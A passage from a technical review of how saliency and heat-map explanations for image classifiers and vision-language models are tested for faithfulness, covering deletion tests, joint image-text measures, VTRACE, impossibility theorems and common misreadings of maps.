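Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether larger models' maps match annotated regions more closely. They compared 11 image classifiers, from DenseNet-121 (7 million parameters) to the vision transformer ViT-L/16 (303 million). The images were chest X-rays of Covid-19 patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays in which some patients had a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). They made maps with five methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and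 a gradient-based variant of SHAP. For an annotated region of 1,000 pixels, their main measure is the share of the map's 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that fall inside it. A random map's average score equals the fraction of the image that the region covers.

| Grad-CAM on | Covid-19 X-rays | Pets | Pneumothorax X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.258 | 0.368 | 0.014 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.253 | 0.411 | 0.013 |
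| DenseNet-121 | 0.221 | 0.383 | 0.024 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.323 | 0.368 | 0.017 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.195 | 0.313 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.203 | 0.315 | 0.016 |
| Average share of the image inside the region | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |

Larger models did not consistently produce maps that overlapped more with the annotated regions. DenseNet-201 did better than the smaller DenseNet on the Covid-19 images but worse on the other two sets, and across all methods most statistical comparisons showed no benefit from a larger model. Pretraining usually improved the classifiers and made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't reliably increase overlap. A map can therefore pass a weight-randomisation test and still highlight regions that no annotator marked.

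On the pneumothorax images, ResNet-18 distinguished healthy from affected lungs fairly well (an AUC of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but its Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the doctors' outlines no more than random maps would. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may rely on cues outside the marked regions. The maps may also be wrong, or too coarse for regions that cover 1.4% of the image, and measuring overlap can't show which explanation is right. For the two transformers, Grad-CAM used vectors from after the last attention step. If the classifier uses only the class token, the patches have no gradient there, so these models' low scores may be due more to the choice of layer than to the models.

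### When the text alone is enough

All the tests so far hide parts of the image but leave the prompt intact. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that such tests fail for vision-language models because the prompt alone may be enough for the answer. For the question "Is there a tennis racket?", they treated a hand-drawn box around the racket as a perfect map and hid that region first. The probability of the answer barely changed, so the map got a very bad deletion score.

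For their general argument, they consider a model that is always certain of its answer as long as it has either the image or the text. Hiding any part of the image leaves the probability at 1, because the text is still there. Every map therefore gets a deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, the best possible, so neither score can distinguish a good map from noise.

A flat curve can still be correct. If the model ignored the image and answered from the wording, the racket had no influence and a faithful map would be blank. The box is then a perfect map only if judged by plausibility. If the model could have used either the image or the wording, the racket did carry evidence and the deletion test missed it. The curve looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires hiding the text as well.

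Ky and colleagues tested eight methods and a random map on three open-weight VLMs: LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion) and InternVL3.5 (2 billion). (Their appendix lists the InternVL model as a checkpoint of the older InternVL2.) They took questions from RePOPE, which asks whether an object is present, and from the multiple-choice benchmarks CVBench and MMStar. They ranked the methods by insertion minus deletion, once for patches of the image and once for words of the question. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of method pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

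Overall, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was −0.06. Nine maps form 36 pairs, and about 17 pairs were in the same order in both rankings and 19 in opposite orders, close to the even split expected from unrelated rankings. Tau was 0.22 on RePOPE and 0.50 on MMStar, but with so few maps, neither value differs reliably from zero.

A method can rank image patches well and words badly. On CVBench with LLaVA-1.5, for example, rollout scored 0.065 on the image and −0.224 on the text, while the random map was close to zero on both. Doing well on patches is therefore not a good reason to choose a method for ranking words. Ky and colleagues go further than this result supports when they conclude that tests of one type of input are unstable and shouldn't decide which method is faithful. A method that ranks only patches well would still be a reasonable choice for a map of the image alone.

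Two results in the published tables are reasons for caution. With Qwen2.5-VL, every method scored between −0.005 and 0.008 on the image across all three datasets, so none differed meaningfully from the random map. This could happen if the model can answer from the text alone, but MMStar consists of questions chosen because they need the image. An error in matching scores to patches would have the same effect. The second result is from RePOPE with LLaVA-1.5, where the random map scored −0.633 on the text, although the average over random orders should be about zero. RePOPE's questions share a template, so reusing one random order for every question might explain this score.

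#### The joint measure

Ky and colleagues hide image and text together instead of testing them separately. At each step, they take the top-ranked share of the patches and of the words and calculate the interaction between them, as in the two-player example for SHAP. The interaction is the probability the model gives the answer with both hidden, minus the probability with only the patches hidden, minus the probability with only the words hidden, plus the probability with nothing hidden. They repeat this while restoring patches and words to a blank input, then average the areas under the two interaction curves.

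| What the model needs | Patches hidden | Words hidden | Both hidden | Joint score at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A map that misses all the relevant parts scores 0 at this step in every row. The measure therefore works as intended when the model has to combine the image with the question. When either the image or the question is enough by itself, the correct map scores lower than an uninformative one. Ky and colleagues use this same case to argue against deletion. The measure detects cooperation between image and text, but a map can be faithful when there is no such cooperation.

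They compared the joint measure with Shapley interactions on 200 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.92. Calculating the interactions exactly over all patches and words is impossible, so they used eight players: the top patches, the top words, and six groups that each mixed some of the remaining patches and words. This calculation took 281 seconds per example, while the joint measure took 11. The Shapley interaction averages over backgrounds with zero to six of the mixed groups visible, giving each of these seven sizes equal weight. The joint measure uses two of these sizes, the empty and the full background, so some of the agreement is built in. The correlation shows that the joint measure approximates these Shapley interactions well, but not that Shapley interactions are the right standard for a map.

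#### The scores

The table gives the average joint scores over the three models. The number after ± is the spread (standard deviation) between individual examples.

| Method | CVBench | MMStar | RePOPE | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 ± 0.10 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 ± 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.083 | 0.084 ± 0.11 |
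| Integrated gradients | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.089 ± 0.12 |
| Input times gradient | 0.092 | 0.112 | 0.083 | 0.090 ± 0.12 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 ± 0.13 |
| Rollout | 0.103 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.101 ± 0.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.099 | 0.128 | 0.095 | 0.102 ± 0.13 |

The three methods at the bottom all use attention, and Ky and colleagues call them the most faithful. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, both designed for vision-language models, barely beat the random map. Ky and colleagues attribute this to the two methods acting like object detectors and highlighting whatever stands out. In one example, when asked how many scarves a picture showed, both methods highlighted a bright red mat on the ground. However, that example was judged by eye, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

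The gaps between scores are small. The random map reaches 72% of the best score, and AttnLRP beats it by 0.029, less than a quarter of the spread between examples. This lead is statistically reliable because the study tested the methods on the same thousands of questions and fitted a model that separates the effect of the method from those of the question, the dataset and the VLM. The lead helps in choosing a method that works better on average, but it is weak evidence about any one map. The 0.001 difference between AttnLRP and rollout is too small to matter in practice.

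Random maps score so highly because every map's curve starts at zero and reaches the same final value once the test has hidden every patch and word. A map can only affect the path between those two points. The final value depends on the VLM. On MMStar, a random map scored 0.172 on InternVL, three times AttnLRP's score on LLaVA-1.5 (0.057). Joint scores are therefore comparable only within one model and dataset, and only as differences from the random map's score.

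Ky and colleagues also ran some methods in weakened form. They used five steps for integrated gradients, though its inventors recommend at least 20. For AttnLRP, they left out a rule that its developers recommend for vision encoders, because the rule caused numerical errors. All the answers were short, mostly "yes", "no" or a letter, so the benchmark doesn't cover models that reason at length before they answer.

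### Evidence that passes through the reasoning

In long answers, a region of the image may influence the result only through words the model wrote earlier. Yuan and colleagues show this with a picture of a police officer, where the cap matters for the answer. Information about the cap first enters reasoning tokens such as "wearing" and "badge", which then influence the answer. The cap ranked 164th among 176 patches when only the image's direct influence on the answer was counted, 51st when the single strongest route through the reasoning was followed, and 2nd when all the routes were added up.

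VTRACE combines this idea with the correction, described earlier, for the low rank of image patches relative to words. It has three steps.

VTRACE first measures how much each token contributes directly to each later one. In every attention head, token $i$ contributes a vector to token $j$. Image tokens have a lot in common with one another, as do the words of the prompt, so VTRACE subtracts the average vector for token $i$'s type. It then multiplies what remains by the attention weight and measures how far the result points in the direction of the total change that attention makes to token $j$. It drops negative values and averages over the layers. Unlike plain rollout, this takes the value vectors into account.

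The next step adds up all routes. If $\hat{W}$ is the table of direct contributions, scaled so that the largest is 1, then $\hat{W}^2$ holds the contributions through one intermediate token, $\hat{W}^3$ those through two, and so on. Each token can only contribute to later ones, so the sum is finite and has an exact formula:

$$R = \hat{W} + \hat{W}^2 + \hat{W}^3 + \dots = (\mathbf{I} - \hat{W})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

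where $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. Suppose a patch contributes 0.02 directly to the answer and 0.4 to the word "badge", which contributes 0.5 to the answer. The patch's total is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.22, eleven times its direct contribution. A token's score is its total contribution to the answer, multiplied by 1 plus everything that earlier tokens contributed to it. This may favour tokens late in the sequence, because they have more predecessors.

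Finally, VTRACE applies the correction, which rescales the image scores against the text scores.

On Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, counting only direct contributions gave the image 0.7% of the credit for an answer. Including routes with up to eight links raised this to 6.2%, and including all routes raised it to 8.5%. Removing the step that adds routes lowered the average insertion score for images and text together from 0.610 to 0.470, a much larger drop than removing either of the other two steps caused.

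The main evaluation used six visual reasoning benchmarks. For each question, Yuan and colleagues kept one response with its full reasoning, then blurred or restored the image in up to 20 steps and measured the likelihood of that response, averaged over its tokens. Each cell of the table gives the insertion score, then the deletion score, for patches alone.

| Benchmark | Rollout | AttnLRP | VTRACE |
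|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.600 / 0.352 |
| MathVista | 0.584 / 0.394 | 0.599 / 0.358 | 0.662 / 0.311 |
| MMMU | 0.627 / 0.444 | 0.612 / 0.419 | 0.665 / 0.379 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.604 / 0.444 | 0.593 / 0.413 | 0.645 / 0.378 |
| MathVerse | 0.624 / 0.384 | 0.610 / 0.360 | 0.684 / 0.296 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.525 / 0.380 | 0.531 / 0.324 | 0.557 / 0.309 |

VTRACE was best throughout, and its lead grew when the test ranked patches and words together. In that test, its average deletion score across the benchmarks was 0.182, compared with 0.240 for AttnLRP and 0.290 for rollout. VTRACE also led whether the model's answer was right or wrong. There were a few exceptions on other models. With the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, for instance, rollout had a slightly better insertion score for patches on VisualPuzzles (0.622 against 0.617).

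The comparison included seven other methods but no random map. Insertion minus deletion gives a rough substitute for that baseline, since random orders should average about zero. For patches alone, the average difference was 0.30 for VTRACE, 0.21 for AttnLRP, 0.17 for rollout and 0.06 for ReAGent, the weakest method. A random order would probably score somewhat above zero here, because the evaluation prevents deletion curves from rising and insertion curves from falling. It also rescales each curve to run between 0 and 1, so the scores can't show how much the image mattered. A response that becomes slightly less likely without the image counts as much as one that becomes almost impossible.

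### Why the studies rank attention methods differently

Kang and colleagues got weak results from attention maps, Ky and colleagues ranked attention methods highest, and Yuan and colleagues ranked rollout well below VTRACE. Part of the disagreement is only terminological, because "attention" can refer to different methods. Kang and colleagues tested raw attention, so their results aren't evidence against rollout or AttnLRP.

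The studies also measure different things. Suppose that hiding a patch lowers the probability of "Two" from 0.9 to 0.5 when the word "dogs" is visible, and from 0.6 to 0.2 when the word is hidden. A deletion test and a test that hides one region and records the drop would both rate the patch as very important. But the interaction between the patch and the word is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0, so the patch adds nothing to the joint score. Scoring patches by the likelihood of a long response would give weight to those that support any part of the reasoning, including a remark about the lawn that was irrelevant to the count.

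The two studies' results agree better where their conditions are closest. Both tested patches alone on MMStar with a model both call the 2-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. Rollout had a higher insertion-minus-deletion score than AttnLRP in both studies, with 0.212 against 0.068 in the tests by Ky and colleagues and 0.272 against 0.234 in those by Yuan and colleagues. On Qwen3-VL the order was reversed, with 0.100 for rollout and 0.179 for AttnLRP, so the ranking also depends on the model.

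None of these tests checks whether a map is specific to one answer. Rollout ignores which answer is being explained, yet it came within 0.001 of the best joint score. VTRACE also ranks patches without using the answer's logit. A good result on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that a method can explain why a model answered "two" rather than "three".

### Matching the method to the architecture

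*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) proposes that a method is more faithful when it reads the mechanism the model uses to reach its output. Rollout should then suit transformers that pass information between all patches, and Grad-CAM should suit networks that keep a spatial grid of features up to the end. The paper tests this on image classifiers, not on vision-language models. The classifiers sorted maps of silicon wafers from chip factories into nine classes, eight for defect patterns and one for wafers without any.

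When removed pixels were set to zero, rollout on a small vision transformer had a deletion score of 0.211, where lower scores are more faithful. Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525 on two convolutional networks and on Swin, a transformer that keeps a spatial grid. The vision transformer was the least accurate of the four classifiers, with a balanced accuracy of 80% against 90% for the convolutional networks, so the more accurate classifiers did not have more faithful maps. Rollout's maps also had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the positions of the defects, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for Grad-CAM on the convolutional networks.

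A difference in resolution may explain much of this. The wafer images measured 64 by 64 pixels. The vision transformer divided them into 256 patches, while Swin's last grid had four cells, so Swin's Grad-CAM map could do little more than pick out a quarter of the wafer. Jia and colleagues treat resolution as part of how well a method suits a model, but the gap would probably differ with larger images.

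Two controls further limit the conclusion. RISE, which averages random masks without using the architecture, scored about 0.1 on all four models and beat every matched method. When Jia and colleagues filled the removed pixels with blur instead of zeros, the order of the models reversed. They therefore treat faithfulness as a property of the combination of model, method and way of removing pixels. Anyone running a deletion test on a VLM should repeat it with another fill before relying on the ranking.

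### A short protocol

For a single map, the tests fit into the following sequence:

1. Run the model without the image, then without the content words of the question. If the answer survives both, expect a flat deletion curve and plan for step 6.
2. Make 99 random maps by shifting the real one, and keep them for the tests that follow.
3. Randomise the output matrix, then the whole language model, and recompute the map for the same target. Reject the map if it hardly changes.
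4. Run deletion and insertion with two different fills. Report insertion minus deletion for the real map, and its rank among the random maps under each fill.
5. Hide the top-ranked region as a whole and record the drop in the target's log-probability. Repeat with at least ten other regions of the same size.
6. If steps 4 and 5 show little effect, repeat them with the key words of the question hidden. A drop that appears only now means that the text was standing in for the image.
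7. If marked regions are available, report the overlap together with the share of the image that they cover, and label it as plausibility.

Comparing methods, rather than checking one map, means running steps 2 to 6 on a few hundred questions and publishing the results separately for each model, with results for the random maps in the same table.

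## False conclusions people draw from heat maps

Even a heat map that passes faithfulness tests supports only the claim that certain regions affected one output by a certain amount. People often conclude more than this, for example that the model reasoned well or made something up.

### "The map covers the right object, so the model reasoned correctly"

A heat map that highlights the right object doesn't show how the model used it to reach an answer. Suppose a user asks what colour the left dog is, the model answers "black", and the map highlights that dog. The map would look much the same if the model had read the colour correctly, mistaken a brown coat in shadow for black, or recognised the breed and answered with its usual colour. Hiding the dog would lower the probability of "black" in all three cases, so a deletion test can't distinguish them either.

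*Two Causes, Not One* (2025) distinguishes omissions, where a model overlooks an object in the image, from fabrications, where it reports an object that isn't there. It traces omissions to correct visual features that the model gives too little confidence, and fabrications to incorrect features that it gives too much. A warm region on a heat map may therefore contain the features that caused the model's error.

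Other errors arise after the model has read the image, so the heat map can look perfect even when the answer is wrong. For example, a model may detect two dogs in a photograph and then make a mistake in arithmetic. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) manually examined 200 hallucinations and attributed roughly 16% to perception, 20% to reasoning that drifted away from the evidence, and about 10% to both. These groups cover less than half of the cases, so the split is rough, but faulty reasoning was at least as common as faulty perception.

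A heat map that highlights the relevant region is still useful, because it makes it less likely that the model based its answer on something like a watermark in the corner. *Saliency-R1* also reports that answers tend to be correct more often when the map overlaps with the relevant region. One can test whether the model used a particular property by changing that property and keeping the location the same. If someone recolours the left dog white and the model still answers "black", it did not get the answer from the colour of that dog's coat.

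### "The map shows where the match came from"

Some retrieval systems search documents by comparing a query with images of their pages. One of them, ColPali, turns each page into 1,024 patch vectors and each query into one vector per token. As *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) explains, it keeps the patches separate instead of merging them into one vector for the page. The page's score is

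$$s(q, d) = \sum_{i} \max_{j} \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

where $q_i$ is the vector of query token $i$ and $d_j$ is the vector of patch $j$. Each query token picks its best-matching patch, and the score adds up these best matches. ColPali's heat map for a query token shows its similarity to every patch.

*Needle in a Patched Haystack* (Zimmermann and Boussard, 2025) gives three reasons to distrust heat maps of the similarity between a query and each patch of a page. Each patch vector contains information from the rest of the page, so high similarity doesn't mean the evidence is in that patch. Similarity also doesn't measure how a patch affects the model's decision. Finally, similarity differs from attention, so a model may attend little to a patch that resembles the query.

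The objection about mixed information applies to ColPali, but the other two objections are weaker there because ColPali computes its score from the similarities shown in the map. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval* uses the same similarities to find the relevant region of a page.

People can still misread the map because the formula counts only the highest patch similarity for each query token. Suppose the token "Kazakhstan" has a similarity of 0.52 with one patch and 0.50 with another. Both patches look warm, but only the first counts towards the score. If someone covers it and nothing else changes, the second patch counts instead and the score falls by only 0.02. The map also doesn't explain why this page ranked above another. If the runner-up's best match for "Kazakhstan" is also 0.52, that token made no difference to the order. Explaining the ranking requires subtracting the runner-up's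 best match for each query token from this page's.

Zimmermann and Boussard tested the maps on artificial pages divided into a grid that fitted each model's patches. One cell was the target, and they moved it through every position. They used four kinds of page:

- white cells with one black cell as the target
- a single word on an otherwise blank page
- a target word among copies of a different word
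- a target word surrounded by filler text

The study compared two similar retrieval models, ColPali and ColQwen, and Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, which was not trained for retrieval. The main measure was how often the map's highest value fell on the target.

The maps became more accurate as the pages looked more like real documents. On the pages with a black cell, ColPali's highest value never fell on the target, although the target usually ranked near the top. A ring of patches near the bottom left behaved differently, which Zimmermann and Boussard traced to faulty vectors from the vision encoder. ColQwen's accuracy also depended on position, ranging from 0% to 50% between cells on pages with a single word.

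The third kind of page tested whether a similar word nearby makes the maps less accurate. When the other word was related in meaning to the target, the share of patches that scored higher than the target rose by 3 percentage points for ColPali and 9 for ColQwen, but fell by 14 for Gemma. Zimmermann and Boussard suggest that retrieval training encourages token-by-token matching, which makes related words easier to confuse.

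These tests measure plausibility, meaning whether a map highlights the word a person would look for. They didn't check whether removing the target would change the retrieval score. For ColPali, a misplaced peak may even be faithful to the model, because the faulty vectors that distort the map are also used to compute the score. Gemma doesn't use these similarities to generate text, so the objection that a map may not explain the model's decision applies fully to Gemma. Results might also differ on real scanned pages, since accuracy varied so much between the artificial ones.

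*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* reports that researchers altered the heat maps of CLIP-type models without changing the predictions. A correct prediction therefore doesn't guarantee that its heat map is right.

### "A weak or scattered map means a hallucination"

When a model invents an object, low attention to the image may only reflect how late the word comes in the answer. In a case study in *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026), the share of attention on the image fell as the answer went on, and the invented words mostly appeared at low points. This supports a link between low attention and invented objects, but correct words late in the answer would also get less attention. A fair comparison would match invented and correct words by their position.

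*When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) traced a wrong "Yes" through the layers of a model. The logit for "Yes" overtook the logit for "No" in the middle layers, and attention to the image peaked at the layer that produced the wrong answer.

Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the amount of attention on an image with its spread. A model can put a lot of attention on the image but distribute it over many irrelevant patches. *Entropogram-guided Visual Realignment Decoding* (2026) describes cases where attention to the image lasted longer but stayed diffuse while the model became uncertain about its next words. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) compared the attention maps of different objects in the same caption. Maps of invented objects resembled one another more than maps of real objects did, and the paper proposes using this similarity to detect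 invented objects. This is the best case for using attention as a warning sign, but it requires comparing several maps, so it doesn't justify judging one map by eye.

A model's answer can also be correct when the map is scattered, because the evidence may be spread over the whole scene, as it may be when the question is whether a photograph was taken in daylight. A weak map may just mean that the answer followed from the text or, with a gradient method, that the target score had levelled off, leaving a gradient near zero.

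#### Saliency between words

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops*, propose a different signal. The title might suggest that the heat map over the image fades when a model hallucinates, but the saliency in question is that of the words the model has already written. For each attention weight $\alpha$, they calculate

$$S = \left| \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha} \right|$$

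where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the token being explained. They average over the heads, rescale the values in each layer, and take the average over the earlier words of the answer. In one example from Qwen2-VL, the correct word "wallpaper" had strong links to the preceding words, while the invented word "blue" had almost none. Zhang and colleagues conclude that hallucinations occur when a model loses track of what it has just written. In 500 samples, the saliency of the user's prompt had no significant effect on accuracy.

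Their main results don't include detection rates, such as the share of invented words the signal catches or the share of correct words it wrongly flags. A difference between averages can't replace these figures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 object words are invented, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 20% of the correct words. It would flag 80 invented words and 180 correct ones.

Zhang and colleagues instead used the signal to change what the models wrote. Their filter rejects a candidate word if its saliency is below 60% of the recent average, and the model then tries another. A second component increases attention to the last few words. The table shows the share of captions with at least one invented object, then the share of all mentioned objects that were invented.

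| Model | Unmodified | More attention to recent words | With the filter as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 48.0% / 13.9% | 38.4% / 10.2% | 35.6% / 8.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 47.2% / 13.6% | 43.8% / 12.8% | 39.8% / 8.8% |
| InternVL, 7B | 46.6% / 12.4% | 40.2% / 10.5% | 34.4% / 7.5% |
| InternVL, 13B | 45.4% / 12.7% | 43.6% / 12.5% | 45.2% / 14.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 25.0% / 7.3% | 23.5% / 6.8% | 19.3% / 5.1% |

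Most models invented fewer objects, but the full method raised the share of invented objects on the larger InternVL model. On LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, increasing the attention to recent words too much raised the share of captions with invented objects to 50.2%, higher than for the unmodified model. A stricter filter lowered the share to 30.0%, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it can reject correct words with moderate saliency and make the text less natural.

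The improvement doesn't establish that low saliency causes hallucinations. Rejecting words that connect weakly to the preceding text may just steer the model towards safer words, and rejecting equally many words at random would have been a useful control. Low saliency would probably also miss hallucinations that fit the text well. For example, "knife" follows naturally from "a fork and a" whether or not there is a knife on the table. A low value for the earlier words can also mean that the model relied more on the image, because the values are rescaled within each layer.

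Scoring a suspicious answer again without the image is more informative than a heat map, but it doesn't settle whether the answer is true. The model may be right without relying on the image, or may rely on the image and misread it.

### "Better-looking maps mean a more trustworthy model"

If overlap with the right region is a good sign, one could train a model to increase it. *Saliency-R1* does this with reinforcement learning, which generates several responses to each question and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Its training set has 8,080 questions, each with a box around the part of the image needed for the answer. The reward is the sum of three parts, one for a correct answer, one for the required format and one for the map:

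$$r_{\text{map}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{box}} c_i}{\sum_{i \in \text{image}} c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is the direct contribution of visual token $i$ to the answer's logits, with negative values set to zero. To include the model's reasoning, the method multiplies the attention from the reasoning to the image by the attention from the answer to the reasoning. The resulting map shows which image regions the answer attends to indirectly, through the reasoning.

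The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and compared it with the original model and with a version trained without the map reward.

| | Original | Trained without map reward | *Saliency-R1* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the map inside the box | 19.3% | 25.3% | 30.1% |
| Map's highest point inside the box | 24.5% | 32.6% | 38.6% |

More than half of the improvement also occurred without the map reward. Accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.2% on questions about charts and from 86.7% to 88.1% on POPE, which asks whether objects are present. On MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 81.8%. Across nine benchmarks, training with the map reward scored an average of 1.5 percentage points higher than the same kind of training without it.

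The model was trained to increase overlap, so better overlap isn't independent evidence that it became more faithful. A model could also exploit gaps in the reward. The reward is a ratio, so it doesn't depend on the image's total contribution. If the image contributes 10 to the logit and 9 of that comes from the box, the reward is 0.9. The reward is also 0.9 if the image contributes 0.01 and the box 0.009, although the model then answers almost entirely from the text. The calculation also leaves out what the small networks between attention steps add to the logits, so a shortcut that works through these networks could remain after training even though the map improves.

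The main deletion and insertion scores come from the 3-billion-parameter model before it was rewarded for improving its maps. On photographs with captions, hiding the top 5% of pixels lowered a normalised likelihood score from 100 to 71.0, compared with 76.4 for AttnLRP, the next best method. This supports the method's ranking of pixels in the original model, but it doesn't show that the trained model depends more on the boxed regions or that the maps remain faithful after training.

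The best evidence for the reward is its effect on accuracy. A version trained with only the map reward, and no reward for correct answers, scored on average just 0.6 percentage points below the full version, so teaching a model where to look seems to help it answer. Researchers could test whether its answers also depend more on the right evidence by editing the boxed region so that the correct answer changes, for example by removing one of two dogs, and comparing how often the original and trained models change their answers. Making the same comparison after editing the background would show whether the old shortcuts remain.

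### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The errors so far come from reading too much into particular maps. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit, which applies to methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the total change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

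Suppose the feature is the brightness of one region, which is 0.6 in the photograph and 0 in the black baseline. Two models give the answer a probability of 0.9 at brightness 0.6 and 0.5 at brightness 0. With only one feature, completeness gives both models the same score, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. But near 0.6, the probability may rise with brightness in one model and fall in the other, so a user can't infer from the score whether brightening the region slightly would raise or lower the probability.

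The theorem extends this to models with many features under two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the photograph with a wide range of behaviour further away, which neural networks usually are. If a user then tries to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart from the score alone,

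$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where specificity and sensitivity are the worst-case probabilities of recognising each kind correctly. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the score can guarantee a better combination.

This result concerns guarantees over all possible models, so it doesn't imply that every SHAP map is useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average behavior. For a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the actual slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained small networks on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests of whether a feature mattered locally or which way to change it. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data,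 but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. In the image tests, each feature was a single pixel, which rarely has much effect, so the results may not carry over to whole regions in a VLM.

Because Grad-CAM and attention rollout aren't complete, the theorem doesn't apply to them, but this doesn't make them reliable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a related proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated.

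Some local tests escape the limit. The gradient correctly detects whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, one can query the model directly. The user draws $n$ random values of the feature within a range of width $\delta$ and concludes that the feature matters if the output changes for any of them. If the output can't change faster than $L$ per unit, and the feature can change it by at least $\varepsilon$, then

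$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and the specificity is 1. With $L = \delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each draw has a 10% chance of revealing the effect, so 22 draws find it about 90% of the time. The number of draws grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 model runs for a watermark of ten pixels, under somewhat different settings. It is therefore much cheaper to ask about one specific change, such as removing the left dog, than to search all the ways in which its pixels could vary.

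### Whether maps help people catch errors

Zimmermann and Boussard say ColPali's heat maps foster users' trust, and *Saliency-R1* treats the overlap between heat maps and bounding boxes as a measure of interpretability. Neither study tested the maps on people. More trust is useful only if people trust correct answers more than wrong ones.

In the wolf and husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, all the students saw the LIME maps, so there was no control group. The classifier was deliberately bad, so anything that made the students more suspicious would have counted as a success. The user studies of structured attention graphs compared two kinds of explanation, but for image classifiers rather than VLMs. These studies don't show whether a heat map helps someone notice that a VLM's answer is wrong.

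A controlled study could show one group a model's answers alone, another the answers with real maps, and a third the answers with maps from unrelated images. It would have to include correct and incorrect answers and report how often people rejected each. Suppose people without maps reject 60 of 100 wrong answers and 20 of 100 correct ones, while people with maps reject 80 and 40. Both groups judge 140 of the 200 answers correctly, but the maps would seem to help if the study counted only the errors caught.

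## How the cost grows with image resolution

Producing a heat map takes roughly the time of one model run multiplied by the number of runs, and some methods also need a lot of memory for attention matrices. Each run requires more computation on a larger image, and the number of runs also increases if the user tests regions of a fixed size in pixels.

### How many runs each method needs

The table counts the runs needed to explain one number, such as the logit for "Two".

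| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, rollout, TAM | The run that produced the answer | 0 |
| Grad-CAM, input times gradient, gradient-weighted attention, AttnLRP | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients with 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| Hiding 50 regions one at a time | 51 | 0 |
| LIME with 1,000 masks | 1,000 | 0 |
| SHAP by permutation sampling, 50 regions and 100 orders | About 4,900 | 0 |

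If the weights stay fixed, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. Grad-CAM therefore requires about as much as two forward passes, and integrated gradients about as much as 100.

The gap in compute between gradient and masking methods narrows as answers get longer. With teacher forcing, one forward pass on a masked image gives the log-probability of every token in the answer, so LIME can use the same 1,000 masks to make a separate map for each token. Grad-CAM needs a new backward pass for each token, unless the user only wants one map for the sum of their log-probabilities. For 300 separate maps instead of one, LIME still needs 1,000 passes, while Grad-CAM needs 301 instead of two.

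TAM needs no backward passes. In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each visual token's final vector by the row of the output matrix for the chosen word. The vectors come from the original run, so a map for another word only needs another row. They describe this as equivalent to Grad-CAM, because that row is also the gradient of the word's logit at the position that predicts it. However, the visual tokens' own gradients are zero at the last layer's output, so the map shows which tokens have vectors that favour the word, not how the logit would change if those tokens changed.

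### From pixels to visual tokens

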